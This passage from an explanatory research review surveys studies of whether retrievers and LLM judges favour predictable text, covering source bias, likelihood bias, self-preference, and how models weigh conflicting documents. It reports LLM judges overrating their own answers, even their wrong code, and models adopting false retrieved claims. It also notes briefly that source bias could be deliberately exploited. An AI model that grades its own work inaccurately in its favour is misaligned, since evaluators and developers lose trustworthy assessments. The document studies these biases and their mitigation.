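Xion and Nejdl also object that the earlier work measured perplexity with ordinary BERT, which may no longer reflect how predictable a text is to a retriever after further training. They reattached BERT's original word-predicting layer to each retriever and computed perplexity with the combined model. For every query, they checked whether the relevant human passage or its rewrite had the lower perplexity, and whether that version also had the higher relevance score. If retrievers favour text that is predictable to them, it should score higher in well over half of cases.

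They agreed about as often as expected by chance, and often less. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO. With about 300 pairs, chance can move the rate by five or six points, so the second figure is compatible with 50%. The first is probably below 50%, but unsupervised Contriever favoured human text, which is usually less predictable. The second figure is more of a problem for the perplexity explanation, because the MS MARCO version favoured the rewrites and should have shown high agreement.

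The test depends on whether the reattached layer still works. BERT's layer was trained on BERT's activations, and training a retriever changes those activations. Wang and colleagues used the same technique and found that their retrievers still predicted words fairly well, which they took as support for one of the conditions of their proof. But Contriever was the exception to the pattern they found, so it may be a poor choice for this measurement. Xion and Nejdl don't report how often the rewrites had lower perplexity by their measure. If the rewrites rarely did, the layer may no longer measure predictability usefully.

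The two perplexity measures are therefore not directly comparable. One shows how predictable a passage is to a fixed outside model, and the other how predictable it is to an altered model with an old part attached. Wang and colleagues also worked with averages, while Xion and Nejdl compared individual pairs, which is closer to what matters in a ranking. The negative result of the pairwise test counts against the idea that retrievers rely on how predictable a passage is to them, but it leaves open whether they respond to features that are predictable to BERT.

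### What relevance labels reward

Huang and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. They measured perplexity with Llama 3 and found that the MS MARCO passages people had marked as relevant were 0.21 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, while machine rewrites were 0.27 standard deviations more predictable than human passages. A retriever that learns what relevant passages look like may therefore score machine text higher as a side effect.

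The mathematics of retrieval training makes this plausible. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best possible score is

s(q, d) = log [p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d | q)] + C(q)

Here p_pos is the probability that document d appears as the relevant passage for query q, p_neg is the probability that it appears as a negative, and C(q) is the same for all documents. Suppose that 60% of relevant passages and 50% of negatives have low perplexity, whatever their subject. Low perplexity then adds log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, to the score. Any other feature that distinguishes the two groups changes the score in the same way. If the negatives were the more predictable group, low perplexity would lower the score.

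To test this, Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. When the negatives were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, positives and negatives should have had similar styles. The average bias was then −0.023, compared with −0.109 when the negatives were similar-looking passages from the whole collection. Style may not be the only reason for the difference, because training with the marked passages also produced slightly worse rankings, and the choice of negatives affects how difficult the task is.

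The same mechanism affects human-written text. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, studied three recent and much larger retrievers. A simple classifier could often predict from a document's embedding alone whether people had marked the document as relevant to any query. Documents marked relevant tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or highly technical ones tended to go unjudged. The retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents that the classifier scored low, even when the researchers matched them with similar high-scoring ones. BM25 showed a much smaller gap. An accurate specialist report could therefore rank below a general overview even when people wrote both.

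### An experiment that would decide

Wang and colleagues showed that rewriting a passage often raises its score and that lower-temperature rewrites score higher on average, but they didn't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of everything else that rewriting changes. Xion and Nejdl showed that the preference depends on training and can reverse, which is hard to reconcile with a bias that all retrievers inherit from BERT. Their pairwise test weakens the perplexity explanation but doesn't refute it, because there are doubts about the reattached layer.

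An experiment by Valentini and colleagues provides a model for a more decisive test. They placed the marker "[X]" at the start of 90% of relevant training documents and 10% of the others. The trained retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker, even though it did not indicate relevance during testing. An experiment on perplexity could replace the marker with predictability. Researchers would write two versions of each passage, one more predictable to a fixed model, and match them for meaning, length and word rarity. They would train three copies of one retriever on these passages. The more predictable version would usually be the relevant document for the first copy and the negative example for the second. For the third, each version would appear equally often in both roles.

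If the preference comes from BERT's original training, the third copy should still favour predictable text. If it comes from the labels, the first two copies should have opposite preferences and the third should have none. The researchers would also need to change perplexity in several ways, such as reordering words in some passages and substituting synonyms in others. If perplexity itself matters, equal changes in it should have similar effects on the score, however they are made. If only one kind of change matters, the retriever is responding to that feature, which is merely correlated with perplexity. A similar design could help with the same dispute about automatic judges.

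### Which sources reach the language model

The two versions of each passage in these experiments are meant to have the same meaning, and so should be equally true. The experiments therefore don't show that retrievers favour falsehoods. But a false document can gain the same advantage as a true one, and Dai and colleagues warn that people could exploit source bias deliberately, much as spammers once built networks of links to deceive search engines. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that retrieval systems can also magnify the effect of accidental errors in machine-written text, because they control what users see.

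How much this matters depends partly on how many documents the language model receives. ANCE's preference for rewrites on SciFact was −47.0% when only the first result counted, but −14.2% over the first five, probably because both versions of a passage often appeared there. A model given five documents is therefore less likely to miss the human version than one given only the first. But when both versions appear, they fill two of the five places with the same claim, which may keep a document that contradicts it from reaching the model.

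## Language models that grade predictable text higher

Developers often have one language model, called a judge, grade another's output, because a model can mark thousands of answers faster and more cheaply than people can. They use the grades to help rank models and choose which answers to reward in training. If a judge overrates text that it can easily predict, the rankings and the newly trained models will favour such text too.

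### How a judge grades a text

The judge's prompt contains the task, the criteria and the text. The judge then gives a score, picks the better of two answers, or decides whether an answer meets each item on a checklist. Researchers usually run each comparison twice with the order swapped, because many judges favour the answer in a certain position. They can also compute a score from the judge's probabilities. If a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the result is 4.4.

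As with the truth ratings that models gave after repetition, a model's grade for a text does not necessarily rise with the text's likelihood, so researchers have to check the data for a link between the two.

A correlation between a judge's grades and likelihood isn't enough to show bias, because even an excellent judge would give a garbled summary a lower grade than a clear one, and the garbled summary is also less predictable. The early studies therefore compared judges with people who had rated the same texts, and looked for a stronger preference for predictable text than those people showed. This comparison can underestimate the bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people may take assertive or complex writing as a sign that its content is true. If a judge overrated such writing exactly as much as people do, the comparison would show no bias.

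### Early evidence

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, named the tendency likelihood bias and proposed a measure of it:

bias = ρ(log P(text | input), judge's score − human score)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the texts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. A positive value means the judge overrates high-likelihood texts relative to human ratings.

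They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on two sets of texts that people had rated: 2,846 English descriptions of structured data and 4,221 corrections of ungrammatical sentences. The overall bias was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on the descriptions, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the corrections.

The bias in the descriptions was strongest for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) and weaker for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood biases fluency scores less because fluency and likelihood are closely related. For data coverage, or whether a description includes the information it should, the bias was 0.40 and 0.24, so a predictable description could get credit for facts it left out.

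The measure has some weaknesses. GPT-3.5's likelihoods were not available, so the researchers used Llama 2's for both judges. The formula also uses a text's total log probability, which falls as the text gets longer. If the judges were harsher than people on long texts for a reason unrelated to likelihood, the result would look like likelihood bias.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human experts on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Summaries that GPT-4 gave 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, while those it gave 5 had an average of 5.34. The averages for the same two grades from the experts were 6.80 and 6.36. GPT-4 also gave higher grades to summaries of more predictable articles. From grade 2 to grade 5, the average perplexity of the source articles fell from 8.32 to 6.51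 for GPT-4 but was almost constant for the experts.

Such averages are harder to compare when graders use the scale differently. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency with the article, while GPT-4 often gave lower scores. GPT-4 was therefore more selective with its top scores, which could make the average perplexity of the summaries that received them more extreme.

### Recognising a text or finding it predictable

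Likelihood bias could explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. Models mostly write text to which they assign high probability, so a judge's own answers are usually more predictable to it than other models' answers. Self-preference could also arise because the judge recognises its own writing.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate these explanations using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested, three of which underrated their own answers.

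GPT-4's answers may have been better in some of the disputed cases. Voters preferred them in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. When one model is usually better, many of the votes against it probably reflect close calls or mistakes.

To test the role of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often each judge chose the first answer. Most of the six open models tended to choose the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. Several newer Llama models did too.

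Wataoka and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the judge had written one of the answers. When the difference in predictability between two answers is the same, a judge that recognises and favours its own writing should choose an answer more often if it wrote it, while authorship should not matter to a judge that only favours predictable text. For four of the six models, authorship made little difference, and the researchers concluded that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for low perplexity.

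The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers left GPT-4, which had by far the strongest self-preference, out of the perplexity test because its perplexities were unavailable. Authorship made little difference for four models, but two of them had no clear self-preference to explain. The researchers also didn't change any answer's perplexity while holding its quality constant, so predictable answers may have had other features that the judges favored.

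### When a model's own answer is better

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by using mathematics, knowledge and programming questions whose answers can be checked. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models.

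Strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own. But when only the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on knowledge questions.

A preference for its own text isn't needed to explain this. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may make the same mistake when grading it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Both answers faced the same opponent:

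excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's wrong answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, the votes for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The results varied considerably between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
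| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 37.6% | +9.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers. The overall findings were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This suggests that the judges often voted for an answer because they had made the same error themselves, not because of how it was written.

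This limits how far perplexity can explain self-preference. If judges favoured their own answers mainly because they were more predictable, replacing those answers with less predictable ones should have removed much of the preference. But the subtraction also cancels any advantage that both wrong answers share, including predictable wording. The experiment therefore does not rule out a likelihood bias that also applies to other models' text.

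Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded as roughly equal in quality. They measured how often each model chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when other models had written both. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

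Some of these models could barely tell good answers from bad ones, but four capable judges clearly underrated their own answers. Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain this, since every judge that Wataoka and colleagues checked gave its own answers lower perplexity on average. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, and their estimates of quality depend on two other judges.

Studies with other controls also have conflicting results. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers and the average preference of unrelated judges, and found that none of the three model families it examined significantly preferred its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, all eight judges of medical answers ranked their own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. Disagreement with a panel is weaker evidence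 of error than disagreement with a checkable answer, but the consistency across judges is notable.

Checkable criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether computer code passed specific tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. The judge may again be repeating an error it made when writing the code, since it might have avoided a fault it could detect. That explanation is less plausible for simple instructions such as "no commas". On those, 11 of 12 judges leaned towards their own output, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

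The effect of model size depends on what a study measures. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent estimate of quality from the score a judge gives its own output, and finds less bias in larger models. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to stand by their own wrong answers. Both findings can be true because stronger models give fewer wrong answers.

### Authorship without a writing style

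Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then graded the selections. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the selections still differed by model.

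When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. The average advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This fits the idea that self-preference depends on familiar wording, but it also fits the idea that a judge recognises its own style.

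The preference returned when the selections were labelled. The judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. The selections were the same under both labels, so the difference evidently came from the stated authorship, not from how predictable the wording was.

### Perplexity and language

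In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues asked whether a preference for low perplexity could explain why judges favour answers in English. They used 11,478 exam questions in English and 14 other languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with instructions to ignore the language. On English questions, most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was in English than when it was in another language.

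For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained as a judge, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even at equal perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when the alternative was also in English. Adding language to a regression improved the fit most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

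The calculation may understate the influence of familiar style. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's own style, then measured perplexity only over the words that gave the answer. This made perplexity a better measure of whether the judge found the content probable, but removed much of the stylistic difference that likelihood bias is supposed to involve. They also acknowledge that the rewriting may have added noise, which would weaken the correlation.

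### Reducing the bias

Ohi and colleagues reduced likelihood bias by changing the examples in the judge's prompt. They chose eight texts on which the judge's bias was strongest and showed them with the scores people had given. On the data descriptions, Llama 2's bias was 0.17 with eight random examples and 0.02 with the chosen ones. GPT-3.5's bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, but the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The improvements in overall bias on the grammar corrections were small and not statistically significant.

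Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This makes it harder for one familiar feature to raise every score. The method reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but that average includes a 69.9% drop for LongCat-Flash-Chat, and the other three improved much less.

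Asking a judge to reason before its verdict has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and models trained for long reasoning improved the most. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference with reasoning. Reasoning may help a judge detect errors in general without reducing its preference for its own answers.

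Several judges can also vote. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Voting would do little about a preference that all the judges share, such as one for standard prose. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight when it finds an answer especially predictable, but they didn't test this.

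### From better writing to more reliable sources

Most of these judges rated the quality of an answer. Concluding that a model would also find a predictable source more credible requires assuming that it treats good writing as a sign of reliability. Pombal and colleagues give some reason to doubt this assumption, since they found that self-preference on a medical benchmark was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy.

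Judging quality by presentation would be a poor way to find the truth. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between how relevant an answer was to the question and whether it was correct. An answer that looks suitable can evidently be wrong, though relevance isn't the same as likelihood. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), earlier work by Wu and Aji found that judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones.

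Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing the missing assumption, because one answer in every pair was false. Their judges sometimes chose a false answer in English over a true one in another language, so an answer's language can outweigh its truth. But the bias toward English remained when the answers had equal perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show that predictability caused it.

In the work on wrong answers, a judge often accepted an error that it would make itself, even when another model wrote it. A model that has learned the false claim that camels store water in their humps may therefore prefer a page that repeats the claim to one that corrects it, even if both are equally well written.

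## How models choose between conflicting sources

When a language model answers a question from retrieved documents, a document may contradict what the model learned in training, or two documents may contradict each other. If models trusted text because it was predictable, they would tend to favour the more predictable claim in both kinds of conflict. Few experiments on such conflicts measure the documents' likelihood. Most vary something related to it, such as how far a claim is from the truth, how often it appears or who makes it.

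### A document against the model's memory

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. For each question, they took a passage containing the correct answer and replaced that answer with increasingly wrong ones. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and cities, they had a model write slight, significant and comical changes, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

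Each model answered every question without the passage and then with it. The table shows what happened when exactly one of the two, the model's first answer or the passage, was right:

| Model | Model right: adopted the passage's wrong answer | Model right: kept its own answer | Passage right: adopted its answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
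| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between GPT-4o and Claude Opus is still informative. They accepted correct passages equally often, but Claude Opus accepted wrong ones about half as often, so the difference isn't just a general tendency to keep its own answers. Wu and colleagues also instructed the models in the prompt to use the retrieved text, which accounts for some of the errors. When they let GPT-4 use its own judgement as well, it followed the passages less often.

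The models were less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The correct figure was 30 mg, and GPT-4o had answered 20 mg from memory. When shown passages with the figure altered, it accepted 45 mg but kept its own answer when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without the passage. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At −0.45, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence made a model 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage.

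Wu and colleagues used this finding to correct the models' answers. Their method compares the average token probability of the answer given with the passage to that of the answer given without it, and keeps the answer with the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Accuracy here gives equal weight to cases in which only the model was right and cases in which only the passage was. Because the two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, they also tried comparing percentiles, which rank each answer's probability among answers of its own kind. This raised accuracy to 75.4%. GPT-4o adopted wrong passages about two-thirds less often, but kept its own wrong answers about four times as often. The correction was still worthwhile, since replacing answers at random, with the same rate of wrongly kept answers, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

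Both probabilities in this correction are for the model's answer, not the passage. Changing one number barely affects the perplexity of a long passage, so a perplexity filter could hardly distinguish the passage with 30 mg from the one with 300 mg. Answer confidence is more useful here because it concerns the disputed fact.

Models' tendency to reject larger errors looks more like a preference for predictable text. A model may reject "Blob Lawnface" because the name is improbable in any sentence, or because it conflicts with the name the model learned in training. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the likelihood of the altered words, so their results can't separate these explanations. Under either one, a model is most likely to accept a small, plausible error, which in a drug dose may be the most dangerous kind.

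### Why the size of a disagreement isn't enough

Distrusting passages that differed greatly from the model's own answer worked well in *ClashEval* partly because the researchers had created so many of these large differences by corrupting passages. If a model misremembers a dose by a factor of ten, a correct document will differ from its answer as much as a badly corrupted document differs from a correct answer.

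Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that such conflicts need an explicit prior, meaning an estimate, made before looking at the case, of how often the documents in a given setting are right. They apply Bayes' theorem to conflicts in which the document and the model give different answers:

log [P(document right | E) / P(model right | E)] = log (r_d / r_m) + log [P(E | document right) / P(E | model right)]

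E is the evidence about the particular case, while r_d and r_m are the shares of such conflicts in which the document and the model, respectively, are right. Suppose the evidence is three times as probable if the model is right as it is if the document is right. In a collection where the document is right in 60% of conflicts and the model in 30%, the odds in favour of the document are 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, so the model's answer is the better choice. If the document is right in 80% and the model in 10%, the same evidence gives odds of 8 × 1/3, or 8 to 3, and the document's answer is the better choice.

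The same formula shows why we can't use the size of a disagreement to decide whether the document or the model is right. If large disagreements are equally common in both cases, the last term is log 1, or zero. Pham Van and Tran checked this with AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model towards a document more strongly the more the document changes the model's next-token probabilities. With false documents, the average strength of the push was 0.375 when Llama 3.1 8B had learned the answer and 0.367 when it hadn't, a difference well within chance. In 267 cases where the model had learned the answer and the document was false, the model answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD. The unmodified model was wrong in 19.9% of them, mostly because it often declined to answer.

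A system that always follows the same rule will also do badly somewhere. Pham Van and Tran give one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer and give none for declining. If π is the share of documents with an answer that give the right one, the average score of a fixed rule is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when all the documents are right and S(0) its score when they are all wrong. To measure the two ends, they built a benchmark called GRACE, which asks the same question with correct, incomplete, false and contradictory facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. With a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters, methods that tended to follow the documents scored between 64 and 72 points out of 100 on correct facts and between −57 and −74 on false ones. A method with scores of 70 and −65 would average 56.5 where 90% of documents are right,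 but −24.5 where only 30% are. Methods that relied on the model's memory avoided the heavy losses but gained much less from correct documents.

Their own system asks the user for π. Before answering, the model writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the document, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. A classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and the system answers only if the best one exceeds 50%. The classifier learned from data in which a quarter of the documents were right, so its odds for any answer taken from a document need adjusting:

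new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

An answer with a 40% chance of being right has odds of 2 to 3. If the user states that half the documents are right, the multiplier is 3 and the new odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The system would have declined to give this answer before the adjustment, but now gives it.

With the correct π, the Qwen version beat the best alternative on GRACE by 25.7 points when a tenth of the documents were correct and by 21.3 when half were. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, where following the documents is already the best policy. Results were less favourable on *ClashEval*, for which Pham Van and Tran had preregistered their hypotheses. A Llama version beat most alternatives with a score of −29.1, but a method that ignored the passages and often declined to answer scored −9.5. The classifier's probabilities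 were much too high on this unfamiliar material. The registered prior of 25% was also too high, since only 11% of the passages were unaltered. On questions about housing law, where the model knew little, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

These results support using a prior, but they also show how much its accuracy matters. The system can't infer π from a single question, so whoever runs it has to estimate π, presumably by checking a sample of documents. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of fluency has the same limit, because it also makes belief in a fluent statement depend on the share of statements that are true. A likelihood score can at best supply the evidence term in the formula.

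### Which web pages persuade a model

When two retrieved pages disagree, the model has to choose between texts that differ in style as well as content. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this choice with contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to collect real web pages on both sides and kept the most relevant passage of about 500 tokens from each. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer using only those two texts. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and tested every pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these tests in which the model gave that passage's answer.

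They then measured which features of a passage went with a high win rate, including its perplexity according to GPT-2. This is a direct test of whether models prefer predictable sources. The effect of perplexity was small and varied between the five models, with LLaMA-2 Chat slightly favouring passages with low perplexity. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary made no difference. Similarity between the passage and the question was a much better predictor for every model except GPT-4, for which they had only 38 passages to analyse.

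GPT-2 may assign a passage a different perplexity than the model that reads it would, so the test could miss some of the effect. The similarity scores came from TAS-B, one of the retrievers that usually ranked machine rewrites above human originals, so part of any preference for predictable wording could show up in those scores as relevance.

Wan and colleagues also edited the passages supporting "yes" and measured the change in win rate, using passages with "Thanks for reading!" added to the end as a control. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting a passage to sound more objective, technical or confident made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. Adding a sentence that made the passage's position obvious also raised it substantially, though this may only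 have helped the model identify which answer the passage supported.

The edits are further evidence against a strong preference for predictable text. Claude Instant, a language model, made the stylistic changes, and in other studies such rewriting has often lowered perplexity. If low perplexity were very persuasive, models should have favored the edited passages more often. This is only suggestive, because Wan and colleagues don't report the passages' perplexity after editing and the edits changed other things too.

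Style matters more in a newer experiment on single claims. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 false claims, such as London being the capital of France, and worded each in 19 ways. They gave a model one version followed by two yes-or-no questions, and counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They analysed 16 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they used only facts it had answered correctly without the claim.

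Formal wording, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average. Tentative claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. Larger models generally followed the false claims less often, at least in the Llama and Gemma families. Most instruction-tuned models also followed the false claims less often than their base versions, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more.

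Some of these differences are sensible, since "My brother believes" is a weaker reason to accept a claim than a reference book. Predictability probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. Some of the most persuasive versions were written as if for a small child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London", and few texts on geography read like that. However, Du and colleagues didn't measure perplexity. Their results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, because Du and colleagues reworded the disputed claim itself, while many of Wan and colleagues' edits changed the style of the whole passage around it.

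### Who makes the claim, and how often it appears

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed style altogether by presenting facts in plain tables. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, companies and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. Both values were plausible, and no model could have learned the answer in training. The sources were also invented: government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media users with names like "@GrantedMortal7505". The team tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which had to choose answer A or B without reasoning first.

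To isolate the influence of the source, they compared a model's answers with and without the labels:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives value A a probability of 55% without source labels, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the government agency is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference the model had for the value itself, including one due to the value's likelihood. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs and both orders of the tables.

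All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. In their combined preferences, governments ranked first, followed by newspapers, individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The order stayed the same for 11 models when they could say that the question had no answer. Most models rarely said so, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

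These preferences show that models respond to who makes a claim, but not whether they respond correctly, because the facts were invented and no choice was right or wrong. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), another study of how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns against treating sensitivity to such cues as a measure of factual correctness. Governments are sometimes wrong, and Schuster and colleagues don't propose that models should follow their ranking.

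Repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a conflicting value from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table shows how far the average preference moved compared with a single table on each side:

| Social media side | Average change, in percentage points | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.90 | All models preferred social media |
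| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | All models preferred social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 | Models kept their preference for the government |

A second copy of a statement from the same user moved the models by 30 points, while a second user without a second copy moved them by only 6. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving some weight to a second independent witness and none to a repeated statement. The models' behavior resembles the illusory truth effect in people, and it matters because some networks of websites repeat the same false claims.

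The effect of repetition is the best evidence from Schuster and colleagues' experiments that familiarity can outweigh credibility. Repeating a claim in a prompt makes it more predictable, and the style, content and source of the claim were the same in both copies. But the experiments measured the probability of the answer options, not the likelihood of the tables. The models may also have counted each table as separate support for its claim, which could happen even if repetition didn't make the claim more predictable.

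Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The team then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. One copy of the model, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each pair of tables once. The other copy, the student, learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities by reducing this loss:

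loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repeat; student, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repeat; student, repeat)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The term weighted 0.2 preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the term weighted 0.8 penalises any change caused by repetition. Training used 1,500 pairs with newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used governments and social media.

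Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government table competed with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the government table competed with one from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The remedy works well on repeated copies, at least in one small model and in plain tables, where deleting duplicates would also have worked. But it doesn't teach a model to count independent sources. Training brought the effect of two separate tables from different users closer to that of one table naming both users, and the models had given little weight to the second name even before training.

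### News outlets and "epistemia"

A real source's name carries a reputation that a model may have learned. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses sites for accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini misjudged 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick misjudged 35%. The models were more likely to misjudge reliable outlets on the political right than those on the left or in the centre. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training data between right-wing language and misinformation, rather than to a political preference.

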